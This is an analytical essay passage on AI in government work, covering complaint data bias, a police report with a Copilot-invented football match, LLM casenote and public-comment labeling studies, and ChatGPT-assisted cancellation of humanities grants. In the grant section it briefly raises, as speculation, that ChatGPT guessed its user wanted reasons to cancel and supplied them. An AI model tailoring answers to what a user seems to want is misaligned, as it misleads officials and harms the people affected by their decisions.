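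The evidence better supports using AI as a challenger, producing a second forecast that the finance office publishes next to its own. A second forecast costs very little, which matters most in places like Kingsland that could never pay for a fiscal council, and a mediocre one does limited harm because nobody has to follow it. Anchoring is less of a worry here than it was for the inspector setting a fine, because if officials lean toward optimism, a neutral estimate could pull them in the right direction. The finance director should still write down her own figure and her reasons first, so that the council can see whether the AI changed her mind. If the AI's estimate is 2.5% and she budgets on 1.8%, council members can ask what she is protecting against, and overrule her if they would rather take the risk.

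## Who should say what operational data mean?

Operational data, such as complaints and inspections, cover only what somebody reported, inspected or typed in. An LLM can therefore add up a year's complaints correctly, in a count anyone can repeat, and still produce a draft that misleads its readers. The data look safer than a growth forecast because they describe things that have already happened, whereas nobody can check a forecast on the day they choose it.

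### What a correct count leaves out

An invented city has two districts, Hillcrest and Dockside, with 100 potholes each. Hillcrest's residents report 60% of their potholes, and Dockside's report 20%. If a district has $N$ potholes and residents report a share $r$ of them, once each, the number of complaints is

$$C = N \times r,$$

which comes to 60 for Hillcrest and 20 for Dockside. An LLM that drafts a repair plan from the complaint log will probably write that Hillcrest has three times the need. This is reporting bias, the error that arises when some people or events get into the records more readily than others. Suppose the city can afford 40 repairs and divides them in proportion to complaints.

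| | Hillcrest | Dockside |
|---|---|---|
| Potholes | 100 | 100 |
| Complaints | 60 | 20 |
| Repairs | 30 | 10 |
| Potholes left | 70 | 90 |

Dockside now has 20 more potholes than Hillcrest. If Dockside's residents give up complaining, as people in Millbank may have done, their roads will look even better in next year's log.

Analyzing the log more carefully wouldn't show how many potholes there are, because 20 complaints could mean 20 potholes that residents always report or 200 that they report a tenth of the time. Someone has to measure the reporting rate, $r$, for example by sending inspectors to randomly chosen streets. Suppose they find 20 potholes in each district, and residents had reported 12 of Hillcrest's and 4 of Dockside's. The reporting rates are then 60% and 20%, and dividing Hillcrest's 60 complaints and Dockside's 20 by these rates gives an estimate of 100 potholes in each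 district. The estimates are rough because the samples are so small. If residents had reported one more of the 20 potholes inspectors found in Dockside, its estimate would have been 80.

An LLM could suggest this survey and do the division afterward, but it couldn't learn from the log that the reporting app crashes on older phones, or that a Hillcrest council member's staff file complaints for residents. A road supervisor may know both things without having written them down. How many potholes there are is a question with a right answer, unlike whether to use a cautious or hopeful budget estimate. So the argument for involving the supervisor is that they know things the AI hasn't been told, and it gets weaker as offices write more of that knowledge down.

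Recording practices also change, and a draft that compares years can present that change as a real trend. HMICFRS, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, found in 2025 that police recorded 94.8% of crime, up from 80.5% in 2014. If the amount of crime had been the same in both years, better recording alone would have raised the recorded total by almost 18%. At the 2014 rate, police would have recorded about 4.5 million crimes in the year to March 2025 instead of 5.3 million.

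Missing records are harder to notice. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Tracks Involuntary Mental Health Holds on Spreadsheets* (2026), which summarizes a review by the department's inspector general, reports that the VA had no national system for tracking involuntary mental health holds, in which a hospital keeps a patient against her will, and that 64% of its facilities did not track them at all. If an LLM totaled the holds on file, a hospital with careful records would look worse than one with none. Estimating a national total from the hospitals that kept records would also be risky, since they may hold patients more or less often than the others.

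### A football match that never took place

In November 2025, the English football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no visiting fans in the stadium. The city council's safety advisory group had told Aston Villa to give the Israeli club no tickets. The group relied mainly on West Midlands Police, who were worried by the violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

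The police's written report of October 24 cited a match against West Ham in November 2023, which never took place, as Maccabi's most recent in Britain. A member of the force told inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, and called it "an AI hallucination." The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had first told members of Parliament that it came from social media, then that it came from Google, and in January 2026 he wrote to say that it came from Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) accepts that nobody had told him, but criticizes his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity."

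The panel advised the ban on October 16, eight days before it received the report with the invented match. The police wrote that report because the panel was going to reconsider the issue after heavy public criticism. The ban stayed in place. But AI material had also reached the panel before the ban. The Home Affairs Committee found that a police letter of October 10 included questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of which came from an AI search.

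In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), then head of the police inspectorate, listed eight inaccuracies of various kinds in the October 24 report.

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectorate found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | No such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | The Dutch police said 1,200, and recalled mentioning 5,000 for a match in Paris |
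| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan went into a canal, apparently thrown by a pro-Palestinian group |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver |
| Several police officers were injured | One officer lost some hearing |

The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam came from Copilot, but its report doesn't trace each one to its source. Guildford described the figure of 5,000 as a "professional assumption," so people probably made some of the mistakes themselves.

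The invented match was the easiest error to catch, since anyone could have looked up the fixture, and a more reliable search tool would have prevented it. The canal error is more worrying because someone did end up in the water, but the police report reversed who had attacked whom. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment, and the committee agreed. The police also had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. That intelligence supports describing the visiting fans as at risk, but the police mostly presented them as a threat. An AI that made no factual errors could have written either description, depending on what the officers asked for.

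Several people could have corrected the account. The force's intelligence commander for the match did not help prepare the report, and some of the material in it never went through the intelligence unit. The officer who spoke to the Dutch police threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. The force consulted local Jewish representatives only after it had recommended the ban. The panel could also have asked harder questions, since the Amsterdam events were on the public record.

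The police watchdog, the IOPC, is now investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings, and that Guildford may not have made sure the document got proper scrutiny. The investigation is still open, and it covers the senior officers who oversaw the report, not only the person who typed the search.

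The inspectorate's final report recommends that chief constables put strong quality checks around AI-assisted intelligence. It also recommends that members of safety panels declare their use of AI and have a person verify its output, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). Such verification would have caught the error about the West Ham match, but it would have caught the canal error only if the person checking had gone back to the Dutch reports and been willing to find that the force was wrong.

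### When careful readers disagree

The police report was wrong about facts. But many records allow more than one sound reading, and checking such a record against its source doesn't show which reading to choose.

For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. Caseworkers draw up a service plan with each family, listing activities such as a father learning to control his anger. They then record every visit, call and email in casenotes. The researchers obtained 52,748 casenotes on 720 families and chose 100 cases for close study, 25 from each quarter of the range of case lengths.

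Researchers gave an LLM one casenote and one planned activity at a time. The LLM summarized the note, then gave a yes-or-no answer on whether the summary showed work on the activity. One researcher labeled all 6,031 notes by hand and asked two colleagues at the agency about the unclear ones. The table includes Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

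| Length of case | Agreement | Kappa | Irrelevant notes that the LLM called relevant | Relevant notes that it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 0.604 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 0.550 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 0.402 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 0.470 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

The LLM did worst on the longer cases, which the agency most wanted to understand. In cases lasting 233 to 387 days, it treated nearly half of the irrelevant notes as work on the plan. A supervisor who relied on it would have thought families were making steady progress when their problems had changed.

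Some of these errors are weak evidence about current AI. The researchers used a small version of Llama 3.1 so that they could keep sensitive notes on local machines. They had also removed names, which made it hard for the LLM to tell which parent had done what. The LLM also failed to connect a hospital's acronym and the term "Form 1" with mental health treatment. A better model with a glossary would probably avoid most of these errors.

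A better model would not settle whether some casework counts as work on a family's plan. One plan called for the agency to get two separated parents working with a family mediator on custody and visits. The parents kept fighting, and the caseworker ended up mediating between them to arrange visits, which was not part of the job. The researchers' colleagues at the agency said that managers might not count this as work on the plan, but that it might count because caseworkers often go beyond their duties to build trust with a family. A statistic such as "54% of notes show progress" could depend on hundreds of these decisions, and managers and caseworkers have different interests in how they are made.

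Public comments on proposed rules raise the same difficulty, because an agency has to sort them before it can answer them. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested four LLMs on 1,260 comments about a US Agriculture Department proposal on what stores must stock to accept food stamps. They asked each LLM, using five wordings of the instructions, to label each comment as support or opposition and name its main argument in a word or two. They then repeated the test with 17 fixed categories that nutrition researchers had developed for the same comments.

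Without the categories, the LLMs matched human labels of support or opposition 93% to 96% of the time. Their choices of argument differed much more. To compare the four LLMs, the researchers grouped labels with similar meanings and took each LLM's most frequent choice for each comment.

| Result for a comment | LLMs named the argument freely | LLMs chose from fixed categories |
|---|---|---|
| All four agreed | 1.4% | 29.9% |
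| Two different arguments | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different arguments | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement on support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The 1.4% figure makes the problem look worse than it is. The labels for a comment from a convenience store worker who feared that fresh food would spoil on the shelf included "small store burden," "inventory waste" and "small business impact," which an official would recognize as parts of one complaint. The grouping method also depends on a threshold that the researchers had to choose by judgment. The fixed categories are a fairer test, but the four LLMs still agreed on fewer than a third of the comments. Najera and colleagues argue that the categories hide deep disagreement without resolving it, because a comment that makes two arguments still has to go into one category.

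The usual tests of such tools would miss all this. Without the fixed categories, Mistral's model was the most accurate at identifying whether comments expressed support or opposition, at 96%, and an agency might well have picked it for that reason. With the categories, it matched the researchers' choice of argument only 41% of the time, the lowest of the four LLMs, compared with 70% for Google's Gemini. Those scores measure agreement with one human reading of 150 comments, which is open to dispute.

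A dietetics intern in rural Wisconsin wrote that poor families there relied on small local stores that accepted food stamps. Gemini labeled the letter "improves participant nutrition," and the other three chose phrases about access. The human annotator's label was "rule changes accelerate food insecurity." An official who saw only Gemini's label would think the letter praised the rule, but the annotator had read it as a warning.

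The annotator and the LLMs labeled 40 comments independently, then saw one another's labels and could revise their own. The annotator changed 21 labels, and 9 of the new ones expressed ideas that none of the LLMs had offered at first. GPT and Gemini changed 9 each and added no new ideas. These results come from only one annotator, and a changed label isn't necessarily a better one. But the LLMs did help in at least one case, when the annotator decided that a label about poorer people was too narrow because of a quotation one of them had picked out.

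### Reading every record

Human readers rarely read everything, a weakness that AI largely avoids. The nutrition researchers built their categories from a random sample of 303 comments. If only five of the 1,260 commenters made a particular argument, a sample that size would have about a one-in-four chance of missing it. An LLM can read all the comments in an afternoon, though it may still group those five under a broader heading where nobody will notice them.

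Reading everything can also reveal patterns that managers would rather not see. In the longest child welfare cases, the share of casenotes related to the service plan fell because new problems had made the plan outdated. One plan, for example, called for a parent to spend time with a child, but the parent was under house arrest. The agency formally reviews plans every six months, and the pattern suggests that this is too infrequent for the hardest cases. A manager might prefer to conclude that caseworkers were ignoring their plans. The researchers found the pattern by relying on hand labels and using the LLM to sort notes by theme. The LLM's own relevance labels would have obscured the decline, because it tended to mark irrelevant notes as relevant.

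Inspectors have a strong reason to use AI this way because their job is to find what managers missed. Graham (2026) reports in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* that the VA inspector general's staff have used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire answers and physical observations. They also used it in the review of mental health holds, according to Bureaucracy Times. Inspectors who did the interviews and walked through the wards are well placed to notice when a summary misses the main point. Copilot has only their notes on a ward, so its summary would leave out a locked door that nobody wrote down.

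In January 2026, VA OIG warned that VA hospitals had no formal process for reporting and tracking safety problems with generative AI, and so no way to detect patterns in its errors. In its June report, VA OIG noted that the department's leaders stressed each user's own responsibility for the chat tools, including Copilot Chat. This reasoning about patient care also applies to inspection evidence. An inspector general who relies on Copilot should keep a record of its errors rather than leave this to each inspector.

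Another problem with relying on people who know how the data arose is that they often have a stake in what the data seem to show. The supervisor whose crews neglected Dockside can explain the lack of complaints there by saying the roads are fine. West Midlands officers knew far more about their own intelligence than the safety panel did, but still gave the panel a distorted account. Inside knowledge is most useful as a claim that others can test, such as "the app crashes on older phones", rather than a general appeal to experience, such as "you have to know the area".

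This supports giving LLMs much of the work. An LLM can read and count all the records, sort them into categories that people have chosen, and point out where a definition changed or a hospital's entries stop. It can also list several explanations for a difference and the evidence that would distinguish them, which would help a council that suspects its road supervisor. Najera and colleagues suggest running several LLMs, showing how each one read the comments, and having people review those on which the LLMs disagree. With the fixed categories, people would still have to read 883 of the 1,260 comments. An agency short of staff could start with the 266 on which the LLMs named three or more arguments or split over support and opposition, but it would then miss comments that all four LLMs had misread in the same way.

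Choosing the categories should stay with officials, because the categories determine which arguments anyone will see. Explaining why a figure is high or low and deciding what a gap in the records means should also stay with officials, unless the agency has documented its data collection well enough for someone else to check the answer. A city could enforce this with a rule about wording in its reports. The LLM would write in its draft that Hillcrest's residents made three times as many complaints, and nobody could change "complaints" to "need" until a named official had added supporting evidence, such as the street survey results.

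## Who should exercise discretion over permits and grants?

Much of the work on a permit involves no discretion. If a city's building code requires a garage to stand at least 5 feet from the property line, a person or software can check the distance on the drawings. But codes usually also let officials grant a variance, which is permission to depart from a rule where following it would cause unusual hardship.

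Suppose a homeowner wants to build her garage 3 feet from the property line because a creek cuts across the back of her lot. Checking the plan against the setback rule takes a second, and the plan fails. Whether she should get a variance depends on how badly the creek limits her, how much light her neighbor's kitchen would lose and whether she could manage with a smaller garage. Two sensible officials could disagree, and either decision could be lawful.

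| Part of an application | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Missing forms and fees | A checklist |
| Setbacks and heights | A measurement compared with the code |
| Hardship caused by the site | A judgment about this lot |
| Harm to neighbors | Weighing one household's loss against another's gain, often after hearing from both |
| Conditions, such as a closing time for a bar's terrace | A choice among several lawful limits |

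Even routine permit checks can require judgment. On a corner lot, someone has to decide which side is the front before anyone can measure the front setback. If software makes that choice without flagging it, it has interpreted the code, and the report will show only the resulting measurement.

Some of the best-known permitting tools help with routine checks and don't have to decide whether anyone should get permission. In April 2025, California's governor announced that Los Angeles would get software from Archistar to compare building designs with local codes, for people rebuilding after that January's fires. Two months later, the UK government described trials of Extract, a tool built on Google's Gemini that turns old planning records and maps into usable data. Extract took about three minutes per record, compared with one to two hours by hand, but those times don't measure how often it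 drew boundaries in the wrong place.

Environmental reviews mix factual lookup and judgment more thoroughly. In 2024, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested LLMs on questions about US environmental impact statements and found that many did better on yes-or-no questions than on open-ended ones. Current models would do much better on both. Even so, the question of whether a road is worth the damage to a wetland has no right answer, unlike the question of whether the road would cross it.

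Problems arise when a tool goes beyond checking applications and starts recommending decisions. A planning report normally ends with a recommendation, so an LLM that finds a setback violation while drafting the report is likely to recommend refusal.

### Staying open to the exception

Under English law, an official who holds a discretion must not fetter it by following a policy so rigidly that she no longer considers whether the case in front of her is different. The leading decision concerned grants that Britain's Board of Trade gave companies for new equipment in the 1960s. The Board refused to pay for any item that cost less than £25, and British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords ruled in 1970 that the Board could refuse. A ministry with a great many applications may have a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, provided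 it will still listen to anyone with something new to say.

The rule therefore allows standard recommendations, including ones that software writes, as long as the official still listens to applicants. An LLM's recommendations can act as a fixed policy even if nobody intended one. If the drafts lean toward refusing variances, and planners usually sign them, the city has in practice adopted a strict policy on variances. Applicants can't read this policy or argue against it, whereas British Oxygen knew about the £25 limit.

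An agency could easily fail to notice that a tool recommends too few exceptions. Suppose a city gets 200 variance applications a year and 10 of them deserve an exception. A tool that recommended refusal every time would be right in 95% of cases, so its accuracy would look excellent. But if planners overrode only half of its mistakes, the city would wrongly refuse 5 applications a year. The city would learn more by comparing how many exceptions it granted before and after it adopted the tool.

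American law is more permissive and often lets agencies replace individual judgment with general rules. In 1983 the Supreme Court let the Social Security Administration use a grid of factors such as age and education to decide whether suitable jobs existed for people claiming disability benefits. Claimants could still argue that the grid didn't apply to them.

Better AI would help with part of this. An LLM can look for exceptional cases if asked, and it might read a homeowner's six-page letter about her creek more thoroughly than a planner with forty files would. But the law gives the power to the planner. If the planner signs whatever the tool recommends, the homeowner can't persuade anyone who has authority over the permit, even if her letter could have changed the tool's recommendation.

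### The humanities grants

The fullest account of officials using AI to make discretionary decisions comes from *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a lawsuit over canceled grants. In early April 2025, the US government terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that pays for research, books, archives and museum programs. A federal court in New York struck down the terminations on May 7, 2026, and Judge McMahon described in detail how the government chose which grants to cancel.

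Congress set up a slow process for awarding National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants. Panels of experts review the applications, NEH staff make recommendations, and a council of 26 private citizens advises the chair, who normally has to wait for the council's recommendation before deciding. Cancellations were rare. One senior official could recall only a couple in about twenty years, and those he remembered involved people who had broken the terms of their grants.

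In early 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding work on diversity, equity and inclusion, environmental justice and what he called gender ideology. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities rated existing grants by how closely they related to these subjects. Then two members of DOGE, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over the review. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or reviewed a humanities project before. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal," "immigrants" and "gay," and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants."

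Fox next looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH's staff had marked as unrelated to the president's orders. He pasted short descriptions from a spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and give an explanation, all in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI and admitted that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

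| Project | ChatGPT's answer | Its reason, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | Yes | Celebrates historic architecture and culture |
| A whaling museum's new pavilion | Yes | Creates an inclusive experience |
| Preserving radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra | Yes | Shares cultural heritage |
| An edition of surviving Roman laws | Yes | Adds to understanding of Roman history and law |
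| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | Yes | Recognizes the veterans' contributions |
| Discussions of war literature for veterans and others in West Texas | No | Focuses on veterans |

The wording of the question explains much of ChatGPT's output. Almost any project about people relates to DEI "at all," and a 120-character limit left no room for doubt or qualification. McMahon thought ChatGPT might have guessed that its user wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them, which is possible but speculation.

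Fox copied the answers into the lists he sent to NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, under the heading "DEI Rationale." McDonald did not know that the answers came from ChatGPT. On April 1 he asked DOGE to spare projects whose rationale showed no connection to DEI, but added that "it's your decision." Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request. DOGE drafted the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature on them, and sent them from an address outside NEH. About 40 grants from the Biden years survived, including those for the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

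### Why the terminations were unlawful

McMahon gave three reasons for striking them down.

DOGE had no legal power to cancel the grants. Congress had given authority over NEH's funding to its chair, and the president could not transfer it to DOGE by executive order. The government argued that DOGE had only advised and that McDonald had made the final decision, as he testified. The judge called his name on the letters "a fig leaf." She relied on his email and on the fact that he could not explain why some grants had survived when similar ones had not. Asking a signer to explain such differences is a useful test of whether they decided anything, and it works equally well whether the list came from an LLM or from colleagues.

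The terminations also violated the First Amendment. NEH grants pay for private people's speech, so the government could not cancel them because it disliked the views it saw in them, or because it associated them with the Biden administration. The government correctly replied that it doesn't have to subsidize every kind of speech, and McMahon accepted that a new administration can set lawful priorities for future grants. But in the cases the government cited, Congress had limited the funding. Congress had asked NEH to do nearly the opposite, including supporting work on the culture of minority and tribal communities.

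Finally, the terminations violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because the government used race, ethnicity, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to end. ChatGPT had flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction, because the event affected Black civil rights. When lawyers asked Fox why that made it DEI, he said it was "focused on a singular race."

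On the constitutional claims, the government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument." DOGE had picked the tool, written the question, set the criterion and used the answers without any meaningful review. The government couldn't point to one case in which Fox had disagreed with a DEI rationale and kept the grant. McMahon compared the government's argument to that of a lawyer who blames ChatGPT for invented cases in a brief. Once the government adopts an AI's classifications in its official actions, she wrote, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes."

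Under this holding, an agency can't avoid responsibility for discriminating by showing that no employee wrote the discriminatory sentence. The holding is easiest to apply where officials copied the output, as they did here. An agency whose staff had seriously reviewed each answer could argue more convincingly that the AI's reasons were not its own, but it would then have to defend its staff's actual reasons.

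### What the ruling leaves open

The ruling doesn't prohibit agencies from using AI to review grants, and its orders don't mention AI. It also doesn't set out how much a person has to check. The plaintiffs had argued that canceling grants in bulk, without considering each one, was arbitrary and capricious, but McMahon did not decide that claim because they had won on other grounds. So the case doesn't settle whether a ChatGPT answer can ever be a reasoned basis for a decision. NEH can still end individual grants for lawful reasons, and the injunction doesn't require it to pay any money immediately.

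The government's most serious defense was about which court should hear the case, not about AI. It argued that a canceled grant is a broken contract, and that contract claims belong in the Court of Federal Claims. In 2025, two Supreme Court emergency orders in other grant disputes gave this argument some support. McMahon held that those orders didn't control her case because the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's authority, not on their grant agreements. Her decision doesn't bind other judges because it comes from a trial court.

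The grant terminations would have been unlawful even if the AI had classified every grant correctly. McMahon wrote that it "did not matter whether the characterization was correct." A better model would have avoided the often-cited errors about the whaling museum and the Boston Pops, but it would still have flagged a film about Jewish women forced into slave labor during the Holocaust, because the government did consider that film DEI. Canceling that grant was as unconstitutional as canceling the others.

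Most of the ruling would also hold if no AI had been used. Fox could have made a similar list with his keywords, and DOGE would have had no more authority to act on it. If McDonald had studied the list and adopted it himself, the ruling on DOGE's authority would have lost much of its support, but the constitutional violations would have remained. ChatGPT mainly changed how much work two inexperienced people could get through. They first met NEH's leaders on March 12, and most of the terminations went out on April 2. They could not have read 1,400 applications properly in those three weeks. With ChatGPT, they could get a sentence about each project that looked like a reason, and the government canceled 1,057 grants as DEI.

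### Choosing who gets a contract

When a US agency buys something complicated, it often has to decide whether a better proposal is worth a higher price. Suppose one company offers a sound plan to run a test range for $40 million, and another offers an excellent plan for $46 million. The agency's published criteria don't determine whether the better plan is worth the extra $6 million. Federal purchasing law gives that choice, called a tradeoff, to an official known as the source selection authority.

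An LLM could easily write the whole evaluation of contract proposals. In *Abdicated Judgment*, Tillipman imagines an official short of staff and time whose AI assistant rates the proposals, explains the ratings and recommends a winner in a fifty-page report. The official finds no obvious mistakes and adopts it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation lets her use others' analyses, but requires that her decision as source selection authority (SSA) "represent the SSA's independent judgment" and that she document her reasons for the tradeoff.

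Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, argues that AI makes the paperwork longer and less informative. Procurement law requires narratives, comparisons and ratings, and an LLM can produce all of them even if nobody in the agency weighed the better plan against the $6 million. When a losing bidder sues, government lawyers may have to work out a rationale that no one had when the agency made its decision.

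She recognizes that officials have always relied on evaluation teams, and that courts don't make them repeat the team's work. But she thinks AI differs because an official can question the members of a team, ask them to reconsider and have them defend their judgments. The official may be unable to do this with a commercial AI system, partly because the vendor's license can keep the agency from seeing how it works. This is a good argument against a tool that returns only scores, but a weaker one against an LLM, which will answer questions about its ratings, though its answers may not describe how it arrived at them. Human evaluators don't always know why they preferred a proposal either, but they can testify about what they read and whom they talked to.

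Tillipman would accept AI help in evaluating proposals on four conditions. The output should give readable reasons, follow the agency's published criteria, and point to the relevant parts of each proposal, and evaluators should be able to meaningfully question, change or reject it. Current LLMs can meet the first three conditions without much difficulty. The fourth depends mostly on the agency, because an evaluator can't meaningfully reject a rating if the award is due tomorrow and she hasn't read the proposal.

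TRAX International's lawsuit over a $450 million Army contract for work at White Sands Missile Range shows how hard it can be to find out what happened in a contract award. TRAX first complained to the Government Accountability Office, which reviews disputes over federal contracts. The office agreed that the Army had wrongly assigned TRAX a weakness, but it denied the protest because the error was "harmless," meaning it hadn't affected TRAX's chance of winning. TRAX then sued in the Court of Federal Claims, according to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*.

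TRAX blames AI for the weakness because the weakness referred to things that weren't in the company's proposal. The Army says that the official who chose the winner did not use AI to evaluate proposals but, according to TRAX, won't say whether the evaluation board did. If the official simply adopted the board's findings, the Army's statement may be true but is nearly irrelevant, because the board may have used AI to reach those findings.

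Lawyers disagree about TRAX's chances. One told Federal News Network that agencies now have to prove a person meaningfully reviewed whatever an AI produced. That seems too strong. No federal purchasing rule specifically covers AI in bid evaluation, and other experts in the same report expected TRAX to struggle to show the award was arbitrary. At the time, the court had not ruled, and TRAX still had to survive a possible motion to dismiss before it could demand the Army's records of AI use.

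The Government Accountability Office's answer suggests that a losing company usually can't win a bid protest over an invented weakness that didn't change the winner, however the weakness got into the evaluation. That is reasonable for the company, since rerunning a competition to reach the same result would waste money. But it does little to stop a board from pasting in the next evaluation without reading it.

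### Peer review of research proposals

Research funders have been stricter than purchasing offices. In June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health barred its peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyze grant applications or write their critiques. That December, the National Science Foundation told reviewers not to put any part of a proposal into an AI tool the agency had not approved. In 2024, UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, told assessors not to use generative AI to evaluate applications.

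These rules offer only limited support for leaving judgment to human reviewers, because a major reason for them was confidentiality. A proposal contains unpublished ideas, and a reviewer who pastes it into a public chatbot sends those ideas to a company. A funder could avoid this by running a model on its own computers, and the National Science Foundation's rule leaves room for that because it covers only unapproved tools.

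Another reason would apply even if the model were secure. Funders ask for several reviewers because they want independent opinions. If three reviewers all start from the same LLM critique, the funder may be getting one opinion three times, and their agreement will look like strong evidence that the critique was right. Reviewers could avoid this by recording their own views before reading the critique, as the director did with her drainage report.

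### Would AI treat applicants more equally?

Leaving discretion with officials can be unfair, because applicants with similar cases can get different answers depending on who reviews them. A city could instead write down its criteria for variances and have an LLM apply them to everyone.

Fox's review was equal in this narrow sense because he asked ChatGPT the same question, with the same limit on the answer, about every grant he gave it. The grant concerning Chinese American veterans still ended up on the termination list, while the one concerning veterans in West Texas did not. Defenders of AI could fairly blame the criterion, since a fair question might have produced fair results. But the results would then depend on who writes the question, and that person exercises discretion over every applicant at once.

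Sometimes officials can write criteria so complete that no discretion remains. If a city always lets people build closer to the property line on lots narrower than 40 feet, it should put that in the code. Homeowners would then know what they could build, and software could issue the permits. Germany's bar on automating discretionary decisions would no longer be an obstacle, provided a law authorized the automation. Officials who make the same exception every month should probably write it into the code more often than they do.

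Other criteria can't be fully defined in advance. NEH's statute supports programs of "substantial scholarly and cultural significance," and humanities experts disagree about what that includes. An LLM would have to settle on one interpretation, perhaps one that undervalues local history. If applications are divided among five review panels and one has this bias, about a fifth of local historians will be at a disadvantage. If one LLM with the same bias reviews every application, all local historians will be at a disadvantage year after year, and the results will look consistent.

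The single LLM does have one advantage in that people can test it. A funder could send it the same proposal twice with only the subject's ethnicity changed and see whether the answer changed too. Nobody can do that reliably with a panel of professors who remember the first version. Fox's spreadsheets also made the discrimination at NEH easy to prove, because each flagged project had a reason written next to it. If he and Cavanaugh had read the descriptions and decided without writing anything down, the plaintiffs would have had a much harder case. The plaintiffs got the spreadsheets only after the judge rejected the government's first set of 27 documents as incomplete and ordered it to produce more.

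These advantages don't require the AI to make the decision. Once the planner has reached a view on the homeowner's garage, an LLM could search twenty years of variances for similar lots and show her the closest matches. If the city allowed three other garages near the creek and she wants to refuse this one, she would have to explain the difference. She might have a good explanation, such as a flood two years ago that moved the creek's bank. If she doesn't, she should approve the garage.

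## What makes a public record defensible when AI wrote the first version?

If the city refuses to allow the homeowner's garage and she appeals, the people who hear her case will have only the city's papers. Those papers must show what the planner knew, who decided, when, and why. A judge needs the reason to test whether it was lawful. An auditor may want to know whether the planner looked at the flood map before refusing or only after the homeowner complained.

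Flaws in a file used to be visible, such as an empty box where the reason should be or a memo that contradicted the letter. An LLM can fill the box and remove the contradiction, so the file looks better but may show less about what happened.

### Reasons from before and after the decision

Under the *Chenery* rule, a court can uphold a US agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The rule comes from a case in which the managers of a utility holding company bought its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering their plans to reorganize it. The SEC refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other investors, relying on what it took to be judges' rules about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that those rules did not support the refusal. The SEC's lawyers had a better argument, based on the commission's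 experience with reorganizations, but the Court would not uphold the order on a ground the SEC had not used. Justice Frankfurter (1943) wrote in *Securities and Exchange Comm'n vs. Chenery Corp* that an agency's grounds must be "clearly disclosed and adequately sustained."

Courts are more lenient with Congress and lower courts than with agencies. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* observes that courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds Congress never stated, and that appeals courts affirm rulings that reached the right result for the wrong reason.

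The rule doesn't stop an agency from trying again. The SEC reconsidered, reached the same result with reasons of its own, and won when the case came back in 1947 (*SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, opinion by Justice Murphy). An agency that got it wrong the first time had to go back and reason properly. An LLM reduces that burden, since it can write a replacement set of reasons in minutes.

*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) explains when a court may look beyond an agency's documents. Transportation Secretary John Volpe had approved money for a highway through a park in Memphis, which Congress had forbidden unless there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. Volpe gave no explanation at the time, but his department wrote one for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court rejected it as an after-the-fact rationalization and sent the case back for review on the full administrative record, the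 material the agency had before it when it decided. Volpe eventually concluded that he could not rule out an alternative, and the highway never crossed the park.

The Court also set out when judges may question officials. If an agency made findings when it decided, challengers need a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior to question its officials. If it made none, questioning them may be the only way to learn why they acted, so an official who left no explanation risked having to testify. An official who did not consider the matter, despite any duty to reason, can now attach two pages of findings written by an LLM, and most judges will not inquire further.

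The prompt may be the only evidence that a planner refused an application for an improper reason. Suppose one planner types "assess this application against the variance criteria," reads the answer and the plans, and refuses. Another has already decided to refuse because the neighbor knows the mayor, and types "write reasons for refusing this variance." The two letters could match word for word, and everything in both could be true. A better model would only make the second letter more convincing. But the second prompt alone proves nothing, because a planner with good reasons might ask for the same thing to save typing.

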